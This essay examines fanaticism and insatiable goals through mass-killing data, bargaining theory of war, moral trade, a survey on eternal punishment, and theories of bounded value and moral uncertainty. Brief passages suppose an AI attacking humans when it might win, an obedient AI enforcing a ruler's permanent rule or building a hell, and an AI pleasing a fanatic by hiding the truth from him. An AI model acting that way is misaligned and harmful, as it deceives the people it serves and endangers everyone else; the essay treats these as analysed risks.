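To see how often fanaticism leads to mass killing, Althaus and colleagues looked for events since 1800 in which people intentionally killed more than 100,000 others. They found 116, with 266 million deaths in total, 181 million (68%) of them in the ten worst events. In eight of those ten, they judged that totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism was at least among the handful of most important causes. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, mainly to competition between great powers and to greed, respectively.

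They counted only intentional killing because they wanted to know what people do on purpose, and they think this will matter more as technology gives people greater control over events. So the list leaves out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million. It does include the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

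One objection is that this is circular, since counting only deliberate killing would turn up fanatics. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or power, as Leopold's men did. That is right, but excluding famines still affects the result. Althaus thinks that counting them would add the Great Leap Forward, the British colonial famines and a Chinese famine of 1907. Only the first is clearly the work of fanatics. If these three replaced three fanatical cases, six of the top ten would still be fanatical.

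The filter also makes liberal powers look better. The count includes a government that shoots 100,000 people but not one that lets millions starve because it believes in free markets. The authors also applied the rule unevenly. For three nineteenth-century cases with poor records, including China's Taiping Rebellion, they counted deaths from hunger and disease as well as violence. The starting date matters too, because the Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Democracies account for less than 3% of deaths in the authors' wider tally by type of government, but the same choices affect that figure.

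The reader who brought up Genghis Khan also thought that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the worst atrocities in history, and that both happened because one side was much stronger. On this view, the stronger side would have committed atrocities whatever its ideology. The authors replied that the United States was overwhelmingly powerful from about 1990 to 2015, when comparatively few people died in wars between states. This shows that power doesn't always lead to mass killing, but not that the powerful kill on that scale only when they hold a fanatical ideology.

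The number eight also depends on how the authors divided up history. They split the Second World War into three entries, and adjusting for world population would probably have added the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduced the eight to seven. They acknowledge that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. Their weaker claim, that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from deliberate mass violence since 1800, is much safer than the exact count.

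Even that claim is about fanaticism, and the study does not record whether each movement's goal could be satisfied. The leader of the Taiping Rebellion believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and fought to cleanse the world of demons, in a war that killed over 20 million people. He lost, so nobody knows whether his Heavenly Kingdom would have stopped fighting after a victory or kept finding new enemies to call demons.

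## How do insatiable goals make other dangers worse?

Whether a movement goes to war depends partly on what it could get by staying at peace. Shulman used this idea to work out when a powerful AI would attack people if it might win but couldn't be sure. The answer depends on how much the AI values cooperating, compared with winning and with losing. The same comparison applies to a government or a sect.

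Suppose a peace deal would give a party 10% of everything at stake. Victory would give it everything, which it values at 1, and defeat would leave it with nothing, which it values at 0. If its chance of winning is p, war is worth p to it, so it fights if p is greater than the deal's value to it.

| How the party values resources | Value of the 10% deal | It fights if its chance of winning is above |
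|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 10% |
| Unbounded, diminishing returns (square root) | 0.32 | 32% |
| Bounded | 0.95 | 95% |
| Any compromise is worthless | 0 | 0% |

The bounded party values r units at r/(r + 1), scaled so that all 170 units at stake are worth 1. If the stakes grew to 17,000 units, a deal giving it 10% of them would be worth 0.9995 to it, so it would hardly ever fight. The linear party would still fight whenever its chance of winning was above 10%.

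So far the example has not counted any losses from fighting. For the bounded party, victory is worth only 0.05 more than the deal, so if its losses would be greater than that, the war isn't worth fighting even when it is certain to win. The linear party would accept losses of up to 0.9 for a certain victory.

A satiable party keeps the peace largely because it has a lot to lose, so its restraint also depends on what the winner would leave it after a defeat. If the loser would keep 5% of the resources, the bounded party would still have 0.9 of its value after losing, and would fight at any chance of winning above 50% if the war itself destroyed nothing.

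Shulman also suggests that people could make an attack less likely by committing to make cooperation nearly as good for the AI as successful aggression. How much they would have to offer depends on what the other side wants. To deter a party with an even chance of winning a war that uses up no resources, its opponent would have to offer about 0.6% of the resources if the value the party places on them is bounded, and half if that value is linear. Nobody has measured such values for a real government, so these figures only illustrate why an insatiable opponent should be harder to deter with an offer.

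### Why greedy parties should still settle

A linear party with an even chance of winning a war would refuse an offer of 10%, but its opponent could offer more. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that there should almost always be an offer both sides prefer to war, because war destroys things they could have shared.

In one of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first side would win a war with probability p, and the two sides would lose a and b by fighting, measured as shares of what is at stake. If each side values its share linearly, both prefer to war any deal that gives the first side a share between p − a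 and p + b.

Two empires that each want the whole world could still agree on a border that roughly reflects their relative strength. Greed makes each empire demand more in exchange for peace, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to reach a deal.

Fearon assumes that leaders don't love risk. A leader who preferred a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half would be like a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that because war is destructive, there is room for a deal even with gamblers. The two sides could, for example, draw lots at the same odds as the war and save what fighting would have destroyed.

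Fearon's argument also assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. Suppose one of the two people thinks fighting is glorious, and counts it as a gain of $30 instead of a loss of $20. The fight is then worth $80 in total to that person and $30 to the other, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics sometimes see war this way, and mention the tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries who travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State. That is decent evidence that some followers welcome a war, but weaker evidence about leaders, who may want the territory more than the fighting.

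### Aims that nobody can divide

Fearon is sceptical that aims which seem impossible to split really are, because most disputes have several parts and one side can usually pay the other. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

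The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody seems to have proposed it. Fearon concludes that domestic politics, more than the nature of the issue, usually makes an issue indivisible.

Sacred values can do the same. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque on it is the third holiest in Islam. A timetable could divide access to the site, but believers who think sovereignty over it is sacred may reject one. Offering money probably won't help, since it made some settlers and refugees angrier in the experiments on sacred values.

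A few people can also wreck a compromise that their own government wants. Egyptian militants murdered President Anwar Sadat in 1981, after he had made peace with Israel. In 1995, Yigal Amir murdered the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, who was willing to give up land that Amir thought God had promised to the Jews. But such murders don't always restart a war; Egypt and Israel stayed at peace after Sadat's death.

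Even someone who considers every compromise worthless should prefer a lottery to a war at the same odds, because both give the same chance of total victory and the lottery kills none of their followers. A fanatic might still refuse because they see agreeing to the lottery as a betrayal. The loser also might not hand over the prize, and Powell argues on these grounds that indivisible aims cause war only because neither side can rely on the other to keep its word.

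None of this requires an insatiable goal. A sect that will fight for one hill and refuses to share it may otherwise be quite content with its neighbours.

### Both sides sure of winning

If both people in the example are certain they would win, each thinks the fight is worth $80, and again no split satisfies both. With costs of $20 each, this happens whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%, for instance if each thinks they have a 75% chance. If each thinks they have a 60% chance, they are overconfident but can still agree.

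Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should make the same estimate. They can disagree if each has military secrets, and each may hide or exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. If they disagree despite having the same information, at least one of them is reasoning badly.

Fanatics can also reason badly because they may think that God or history has already decided the result. Althaus and colleagues give the example of the Islamic State. In 2014, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, it went to war against a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions a year on its military. Its early victories may have made its confidence look less foolish then than it does now.

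Fighting usually corrects such mistakes. Powell cites a later study by Fearon, which found that after a few years of civil war both sides tend to understand each other's strength and determination fairly well. But people who treat each defeat as a test of faith, or as the work of traitors, may learn much more slowly. A link between fanatical certainty and overconfidence is therefore plausible, and some famous wars fit it. Insatiability adds little to this overconfidence, since a person can want everything and still judge the odds accurately.

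### Promises nobody believes

An insatiable goal does more damage when two sides have to trust each other, because it is hard to believe someone who promises to stop but has no reason to.

Suppose a country has territory worth 80, and a rival with territory worth 20 demands a mountain pass worth 10. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all 100, and each loses 20 from the war itself, so the country can expect to end up with 30 on average. If it gives up the pass and the rival wants nothing else, it keeps 70.

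But the pass also raises the rival's chance of winning a war to 75%. A war is then worth 55 to the rival, so it can demand 25 more. If this second concession makes the rival certain to win, a war is worth 80 to it, and it can demand another 25. The country is left with 20 and would have done better to fight at the start.

The country should give up the pass only if it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to stop there. A rival that wants only the pass may therefore end up in a war because it can't prove this. A country that wrongly believes its rival is insatiable will fight a war it could have avoided by giving up only the pass.

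Powell describes British views of Hitler changing in this way. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Hitler might be starting to expand eastward, but said Britain should not jump to conclusions. By August 1939, after Germany had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

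Powell uses Britain's decision to fight Hitler to argue against theories that blame war on missing information. In those theories, a government that learns what its rival would accept in place of war should always concede it, since fighting would waste resources. But Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. After Britain gave way over Czechoslovakia, Germany may have doubted that it would fight for Poland. Powell thinks this doubt could help explain how the war began, but not why Germany was still trying to defeat Britain in the summer of 1940.

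Stalin posed the same problem as Hitler. In 1939 he demanded some small islands from Finland. Finland seems to have refused partly because it expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact.

Althaus and colleagues suggest that fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises, because someone who thinks you are evil might well kill you but is less likely to keep a bargain with you. This is a sensible guess, though they support it with only a few cases. They think China's and Russia's current territorial aims may be satiable, since these concern places that each government claims on historical grounds, but they aren't sure that either government would stop after getting them.

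The evidence about forms of government is better. Many studies have found that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states, though researchers disagree about why. A fanatical movement that replaces a democracy with a dictatorship therefore probably also makes war with other democracies more likely, whether or not its goal has a limit. The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is weak.

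### Trading with people who want more

Insatiable goals can also make agreement easier. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for an exchange that at least one side makes because it thinks the result will be a better world. In Forethought's example, a person who cares about litter agrees to start recycling if a person who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved.

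Suppose the bounded party from the first table and a linear altruist each own 85 of the 170 units. The bounded party could keep 17 and give the altruist the other 68. The outcome's value to the bounded party would fall from 0.994 to 0.95, while its value to the altruist would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The altruist could easily make up for the bounded party's small loss, perhaps by letting it choose which land to keep.

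Bargains are easiest between parties who want very different amounts. Two bounded parties hardly need to trade, because half the resources is already enough for each. If both parties are linear, each wants more, but simply moving resources from one to the other helps only one of them.

People can also trade because they want different things. One group might care most about people alive now, while another doesn't mind waiting, so the first can have more resources today and the second more later. Or both groups may be able to use the same resources. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values only wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each valued this society 80% as much as what they could build alone with all the resources, both would do better by sharing than by splitting the resources evenly, which would give each only 50%.

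Forethought doubts that two linear views would often find such a compromise, because the best use of resources on one view is likely to be nearly worthless on the other. Views that look similar can be especially hard to combine. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The timing of the bargain could also matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people today would be happy with goods they soon have enough of, such as comfort and security. Once they are very rich, they may want only things they can never have enough of, in which case a deal that would have satisfied them earlier no longer would.

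Most of this is theory. People make small moral trades, such as paying to save a plot of Amazon forest, but nobody has divided a planet this way. Forethought expects that very capable AI could help by finding bargains that people would miss and enforcing contracts that neither side could break. If this worked, it would remove one of the main causes of war.

### Fussy neighbours and threats

A fussy value can spoil a trade because its holder cares about what other people do with their share. Suppose the bounded party also counts every 1% of the resources that other people use sinfully as a loss of 0.01. Its own 10% is still worth 0.95, but the other 90% subtracts 0.9, so the deal is worth only 0.05. Defeat would be worth −1, because the other side would use all the resources sinfully. Ignoring the losses from war itself, the party would fight at any chance of winning above 52.5%, compared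 with 95% before.

When values are directly opposed, there may be nothing to trade. Althaus and colleagues point out that no arrangement could satisfy both Jews and Nazis who wanted to eliminate them. A fanatic may also refuse a good bargain because they believe bargaining with evil people is wrong.

The prospect of trade also creates the danger of extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her money. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob is worse off than if he had never met her. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off, but a threat can make the world worse by Bob's standards even if Alice never carries it out, because he loses money he would have spent on animals.

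Altruists with enormous goals might be attractive targets for threats, since there are so many things they would make concessions to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that people with good values will be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Insatiable goals could make the threats that people carry out worse. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats as harmfully as possible, and the other 99% for good purposes. If harm and benefit count equally, the total value is 98% of the best possible. If harm counts a hundred times as much as benefit, the total is slightly below zero.

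Laws against blackmail help, but it is difficult to write one that covers every harmful threat and still allows hard bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied threats closely and that little public writing on them exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. Any estimate of the danger from threats is still mostly a guess.

### Punishment without limit

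Punishment is another goal that may have no stopping point. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people seem to believe this to some extent, but they want to punish relatively few people and to stop at some point. A fanatic may think that everyone who disagrees with them deserves punishment, and that no amount is enough.

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many would endorse extreme, never-ending punishment. They analysed the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answers. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale, including one that we should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people forever. They also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and what share of the world's population deserves to feel it forever.

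The main results count only people who answered consistently. They had to agree with the statement, choose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and say that at least 1% of humanity (around 80 million people) deserves it.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
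| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. The Chinese and British samples come from countries where religion is fairly weak, so a literal belief in hell probably doesn't explain all of these answers.

People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and to agree with fanatical statements (0.26 to 0.37). The strongest correlation was with the statement that society should always follow the participant's core principles, whether or not others agree. Even that accounts for only about 14% of the variation in participants' rankings. Wanting eternal punishment could also count as fanatical by definition, which would make some correlation unsurprising.

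The survey has serious problems. The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the participants for failing attention checks, admitting that they hadn't answered honestly, or giving impossible answers, such as saying that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve endless pain. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed. Of those who passed, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserve it. Half of the people who wanted an eternal hell didn't want its punishments to last forever, so many of them probably misread something.

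Comparing countries is even riskier. The British and American participants came from one recruitment website and those in the other four countries came from another, and the choice of website can matter a great deal. Among Americans, 39% on the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on the second, which is closer to the figure in representative surveys. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions. With an average of about 180 people per country, chance alone could easily move a result by five points.

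A stricter analysis, with 748 people, gave similar but slightly milder results. So some people probably hold this view, but the survey can't show how many, or how many would act on it. The authors suspect that some participants were rushing and simply wanted to show that they disliked evil people.

Nobody has yet been able to punish people forever, because prisons need guards and food, and prisoners die. Althaus and colleagues worry that advanced AI could remove these limits, perhaps by running simulated minds that can suffer. A believer might then try to make scripture come true, or an AI trying to please people might do it without being asked. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would consider it blasphemy. The scenario is conjecture, since nobody knows whether simulated minds that can suffer could exist.

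If endless punishment were possible, it might not take many resources. A ruler who wanted only to torment a thousand enemies forever might need very little compared with what other insatiable goals require, so other people could find the demand easy to ignore.

### A ruler who never has to stop

Persecutions have usually ended because the persecutors ran out of strength, they turned on their leader (as the French deputies did on Robespierre), or he died (as Mao did in China). A ruler with sufficiently capable and obedient AI might not have to worry about any of these.

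Today even a dictator needs a huge number of people to watch, arrest and fight others, and any of them might refuse. These people also need food and pay, so a ruler who ruins the economy eventually weakens the army. If AI systems did all this work and obeyed only the ruler, a disgusted general or a hungry workforce would matter much less. Althaus and colleagues add that the ruler might escape death, through medicine that greatly extends life or a computer copy of the ruler's brain.

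Some evidence supports the claim about dissent. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, but apparently none of the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. When Althaus and colleagues published their essay in early 2026, North Korea's government had lasted since 1948 and Iran's since 1979. Better surveillance would presumably make such governments even harder to overthrow from within. The idea that AI could keep one in power indefinitely is much more speculative.

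A regime wouldn't have to be permanent to matter. One with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, the average would rise to 10,000 years. MacAskill thinks AI-enforced institutions and the first people who don't die of old age are both fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, though he isn't confident.

A ruler who lived that long might still change his mind. Some researchers have hoped to encourage this by building AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer, instead of following orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, once suggested that even terrorists who were able to build such a system might have become humble enough to let it improve their morals, but terrorists could also steal the system without becoming humble.

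Althaus and colleagues also doubt that a fanatic would want to learn he was wrong. They imagine a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has tortured and killed thousands of people for his faith. To change his mind, his AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. An AI meant to serve his wishes might spare him this and make the world fit his beliefs instead. The ruler might not count new evidence as a reason to reconsider, because he wants to become more devout and treats doubt as a failure of devotion.

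The same authors don't think any of this is the most likely future. They count only three countries clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together, these have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Dogma also makes it harder to do good science, and a government that insists on an AI that shares its errors may fall behind one that wants the truth. But a fanatical regime can steal technology, and it can do lasting harm without conquering everyone. If it controlled 1% of the resources that people could eventually reach, it might be too dangerous to attack and too small for others to care about, much like North Korea, with its economy of about $30 billion.

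## What can limit an insatiable goal, and at what cost?

Containing a fanatical regime from outside doesn't change its goal. Other remedies either change the goal so that its holder eventually has enough, or restrict what the holder may do to pursue it. All of them have drawbacks, some of which fall on people the goal would have helped.

### Settling for good enough

The American philosopher Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that people can reasonably settle for what is good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She gives them a free cabin that is large enough and in good repair, without searching for the best one available. In another, the hero of a fairy tale can have any wish and asks only for enough money to keep his family comfortable. The manager saves herself some trouble by not searching further. The hero could have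 had ten times as much just by asking, but Slote thought his choice was moderate, not irrational.

Satisficing becomes a problem when the good at stake belongs to someone else. Suppose morality requires only that at least 100 patients in a hospital survive. If a nurse does nothing, 150 will survive, and if she unplugs a machine, only 100 will. The rule allows her to unplug it, although she gains nothing and 50 more people die. In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley examined several versions of satisficing and argued that all of them permit people to prevent a better outcome in this way.

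In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), Thomas Hurka rejects comparative thresholds, which require only a reasonable share of the good that someone could do. Such a rule would permit someone who could end a stranger's agony without any sacrifice to end only most of it. Hurka is more sympathetic to an absolute threshold for goods like pleasure, which would require us to help someone who is miserable but not to make a contented person happier. This makes benevolence a satiable goal, at least if it is possible to lift everyone out of misery.

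In *Willpower Satisficing*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell limits how much willpower morality can demand, instead of limiting the results it can demand. Within that limit, people must do as much good as they can. Unplugging the machine is then wrong, because leaving it alone takes no more willpower and saves more people.

Chappell measures moral demands by willpower rather than money because equally expensive demands can differ in difficulty. Suppose someone schedules a large donation while sleepwalking, and has dreamed about it enough to get used to the idea. Letting the payment go through costs as much as deciding to make it, but is much easier, so morality can more readily require it.

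It is awkward to measure duties by effort, though, because a man in a rage may find it extremely hard not to hit someone, and a fixed limit on required effort would excuse him. Chappell responds by raising the limit for people who care too little about others. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, rejects the effort-based version too. *When Enough Is Not Enough* replaces either threshold with a minimum ratio of good done to burden. But a ratio alone is easy to meet, since giving one dollar to an excellent charity does a lot of good relative to the burden.

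These theories would do little to stop a fanatic, because they permit people to stop without requiring it. Chappell thinks people still have most reason to do the best act, and uses satisficing to decide when they deserve blame for doing less. *Deontic Pluralism* (2019) defends using maximising and satisficing for these separate purposes. Permission to do less helps an exhausted donor, but it won't restrain a crusader who doesn't want to rest. Slote's hero, who doesn't want more, is closer to what would help, but reading about him is unlikely to make many fanatics moderate.

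### Putting a ceiling on value

A bound on value seems more promising, because it changes how much each further gain is worth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a choice that makes a bound attractive. One option guarantees a peaceful solar system with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any given time. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future across the reachable universe, and extinction otherwise. On a linear view of value, the gamble is far better, because a single solar system is a tiny part of what 20 billion reachable galaxies could hold.

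Whether a ceiling prevents this depends on what it covers. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe. Suppose r galaxies of flourishing are worth r/(r + 1 billion), so the total value can never exceed 1. If humanity is alone and fills all 20 billion galaxies, the last one adds only about 0.2% as much value as the first. But if other civilisations already fill a trillion galaxies, humanity can increase the number of flourishing galaxies by only 2%. The curve is almost straight over that range, so our last galaxy adds 96% as much value as our first.

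In practice, then, someone with this view behaves much like someone with linear values and would accept most of the same gambles. The argument works only if there is a great deal of value elsewhere. Nobody knows whether there is, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely because the universe seems to be far larger than the part we can observe.

A second version ignores the rest of the universe and limits only the value of the difference humanity makes. This can lead people to choose a worse universe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a distant civilisation contains 0 or 100 units of good. One policy adds 50 units here either way, so the universe ends up with 50 or 150. Another adds 151 if the distant total is 0 but destroys 49 if it is 100, so the universe ends up with 151 or 51. The second policy therefore gives the same odds of a universe that is one unit better. But if a gain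 of x units is worth x/(x + 50) and a loss of x units is worth the negative of that, the first policy has an expected value of 0.5 and the second about 0.13.

Someone who caps the value of good things still has to decide how to count bad things. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 1), and x units of bad subtract the same amount. A world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad then scores 0.91 − 0.5, or 0.41, while a world with 5 units of good and nothing bad scores 0.83. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first world has 9 units and scores 0.9, which is higher than the second world's 0.83.

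Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first method more natural, but with a low ceiling it gives great weight to relatively small amounts of misery. If one happy solar system gets us halfway to the ceiling, one equally miserable solar system gets us halfway to the floor. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with flourishing, except for a single miserable solar system, could then reach no more than half of the possible value. Almost the only way it could gain more would be to find and remove that last misery. The low ceiling was supposed to let people feel they had enough, but it leaves them with a goal that tolerates no misery at all.

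The second method avoids this and is fairly easy to satisfy, but it has odd results. A future with a million galaxies of misery, a million of happiness and one utopian solar system would count as mostly great, because the misery and happiness cancel out. If there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, or the limit is very low, the view may favour human extinction. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Even if the best future were otherwise certain, a slightly greater than one in 10,000 chance of the worst would make extinction look better. Someone who held this view and could cause extinction would be far more dangerous than someone who only wanted more galaxies.

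Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easily the future could come close to the best possible one, not how to restrain a zealot. Their argument counts more against bounded theories of what is good than against bounded desires. A person can agree that a larger happy population would be better and still want only to vaccinate a village. Most people seem to be like this, and the puzzles about distant galaxies don't give them a reason to change.

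### The case for caring without limit

A simpler objection to a ceiling on concern, which many people would share, is that it makes some people count for less merely because there are so many others. Suppose saving n lives is worth n/(n + 1,000). After a million rescues, saving the next child is worth about a millionth as much as saving the first, although the child has just as much to lose. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton's version of this objection, which is that we can always imagine more "sweet little orphans" whom a decision would help, and each one matters as much as those already counted. Baker agrees that the existence of other people doesn't make one person's well-being less important.

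On this view, the shoppers who would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 were making a mistake, and someone who felt the difference would be a better person. Even people who worry about insatiable machines admire this in humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, but in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they express the hope that readers would keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do it.

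The eradication of smallpox shows what refusing to settle for partial success can achieve. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. Eliminating 99% of cases would have been a triumph by most standards, but over 100,000 people a year would still have caught smallpox, and the virus could have spread again. The campaign aimed for zero cases, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

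Smallpox eradication was a zero-tolerance goal, but campaigners could check whether they had achieved it. Smallpox causes an obvious rash and infects only humans, so after two years of careful searching without a case, they could be confident that it was gone. An inquisitor has no comparable way to tell when heresy is gone. Even in the smallpox campaign, though, restraint became harder when only a few cases remained. The historian Paul Greenough describes how, in India and Bangladesh in the 1970s, some teams broke into homes at night and vaccinated people by force.

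Unlimited concern can also lead someone to abandon people. A linear altruist who takes the 0.001% gamble gives up a guaranteed hundred billion happy lives and almost always gets nothing. Defenders of unlimited concern can answer that caring equally about everyone who needs help doesn't commit them to creating as many people as possible. For example, the number of people with malaria is finite, however much each of them matters. That answer seems right to me, and it covers most of what people admire in unlimited concern. But it won't satisfy a total utilitarian, who thinks that failing to create a happy life is also a loss.

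### Limits on means

Side constraints restrict what people may do for a goal, but not how much they may care about it. Under firm constraints, for example, a movement may preach to heretics indefinitely but may not burn them. In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), Peter Vallentyne argues that a morality that permits only the best available outcome is wrong to omit such constraints, because the ends don't always justify the means.

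Moral constraints, such as a rule against murder, raise a well-known puzzle. Suppose a militia will murder five villagers unless Anna murders a sixth. The rule forbids her to do it, so five people die instead of one. If murder is terrible enough to forbid, it seems strange to forbid a murder that would prevent five others.

Robert Nozick replied that a constraint limits how Anna may treat the villager in front of her, who is not a tool for saving others. It doesn't give her the goal of minimizing murders. Frances Kamm added that the constraint gives all six villagers the status of people whom others may not sacrifice. They would all lack that status if Anna were allowed to kill one of them whenever doing so would save more. But the villagers might care more about living than about having this status. If none of them knew which one Anna would have to kill, each would have a five-in-six chance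 of dying under the constraint and a one-in-six chance without it.

I find the practical defence more convincing. Killing one person to save five reduces deaths on average only if it works more than one time in five. Suppose people who are sure they face such a choice are right only one time in ten. If 1,000 of them act, they will kill 1,000 people and save 500. Someone with an insatiable goal will find such choices everywhere, so their certainty deserves even less trust. This defence wouldn't help the villagers if the militia really would keep its word.

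Some philosophers try to avoid the worst cases by allowing people to break a constraint when the stakes pass a threshold, such as a million lives. This helps with ordinary people but fails to restrain those who most need restraining, because someone who thinks the fate of trillions depends on their movement will believe that every decision is above the threshold.

An absolute constraint has no such gap, but it holds however bad the consequences. The international ban on torture, an example in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), applies even if torture is the only way for a state to prevent a catastrophe that threatens everyone. People who support the ban have to accept this, or believe that a government claiming to face such a case would almost certainly be wrong.

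### Doubting one's own theory

A person who isn't sure which moral theory is true can average the theories' scores for each action, weighting each theory by the chance that it is right. Baker describes someone two-thirds convinced by utilitarianism and one-third by Kant's ethics, who could tell a lie to avoid a little awkwardness. Lying scores 2 under utilitarianism and −100 under Kant's ethics, while honesty scores 1 and 10. The weighted averages are −32 for lying and 4 for honesty, so this person tells the truth despite thinking a lie is probably right. In the same way, a revolutionary who thinks the cause probably justifies murder might hold back because of a one-in-three chance that murder is wrong.

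But averaging can also let a theory that hardly anyone believes determine the decision. Szabo and colleagues imagine a firefighting robot in a burning building with time for only one room. One collapsed person is behind the door on the right. There is a 50% chance that four residents are behind the door on the left, so going left saves two people on average. The robot's instructions give 99% of the weight to a utilitarian theory and 1% to a theory on which abandoning a person in plain danger breaks a nearly absolute duty.

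| Choice | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, and the theory with 99% of the weight has no effect on the choice. The theory that determines the choice here is humane, but a creed that threatens endless punishment could determine it in the same way. Szabo and colleagues prove that, with simple averaging, a theory can determine the choice however little weight it has, as long as the numbers it assigns are large enough.

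It is hard to keep such theories out of the calculation. Baker points out that for any theory, there is another that supports the same choices for the same reasons, but on which everything matters a million times more. Because the choices and reasons are the same, it is hard to see what could show that the exaggerated theory is false.

One response is to limit the influence of extreme scores. Szabo and colleagues suggest discarding up to a fixed share of the weight at the top and bottom before averaging. If the robot discards up to 10% at each end, the duty theory is excluded and the robot goes left. Another of their rules uses the median score, which no minority of the weight can systematically control. But under that rule, a theory with 51% of the weight always determines the choice, even if it rates that choice only slightly better than the alternative and the other 49% of the weight is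 on theories that rate it as catastrophic. They suspect the best rule is a compromise that discards a moderate share.

Another response is to cap how much any theory's score can count. Baker tries a cap of 100, which stops a theory with a 0.001% chance of being right from deciding the choice with a score of a million. But suppose an act scores 100,000 under one theory, and a different act scores 10,000 under another theory that is slightly more likely to be true. Both scores now count as 100, so the second act wins, although ten times as much is at stake under the first theory.

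Normalisation rescales moral theories so that their scores vary by the same amount across the available options, which gives equally likely theories equal influence. Baker objects that this ignores real differences in what is at stake. Suppose someone is torn between Peter Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that encourages people to take it easy. Under Singer's view, children's lives depend on the choice, whereas under Dudeism the person should just go bowling. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence, but most people would think Singer's should count for more.

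Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a scale on which every theory gives the best feasible future a value of 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery would have cut an unbounded theory's influence on any ordinary choice to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

The paper also compares a cautious policy, which has a 90% chance of a modest utopia, with a bold one, which has a 70% chance of a nearly perfect future but also a 10% chance of a dystopia. The scale based on the best future strongly favours the cautious policy. Normalising by variance rates the two nearly equally, and comparing the theories two at a time strongly favours the bold policy.

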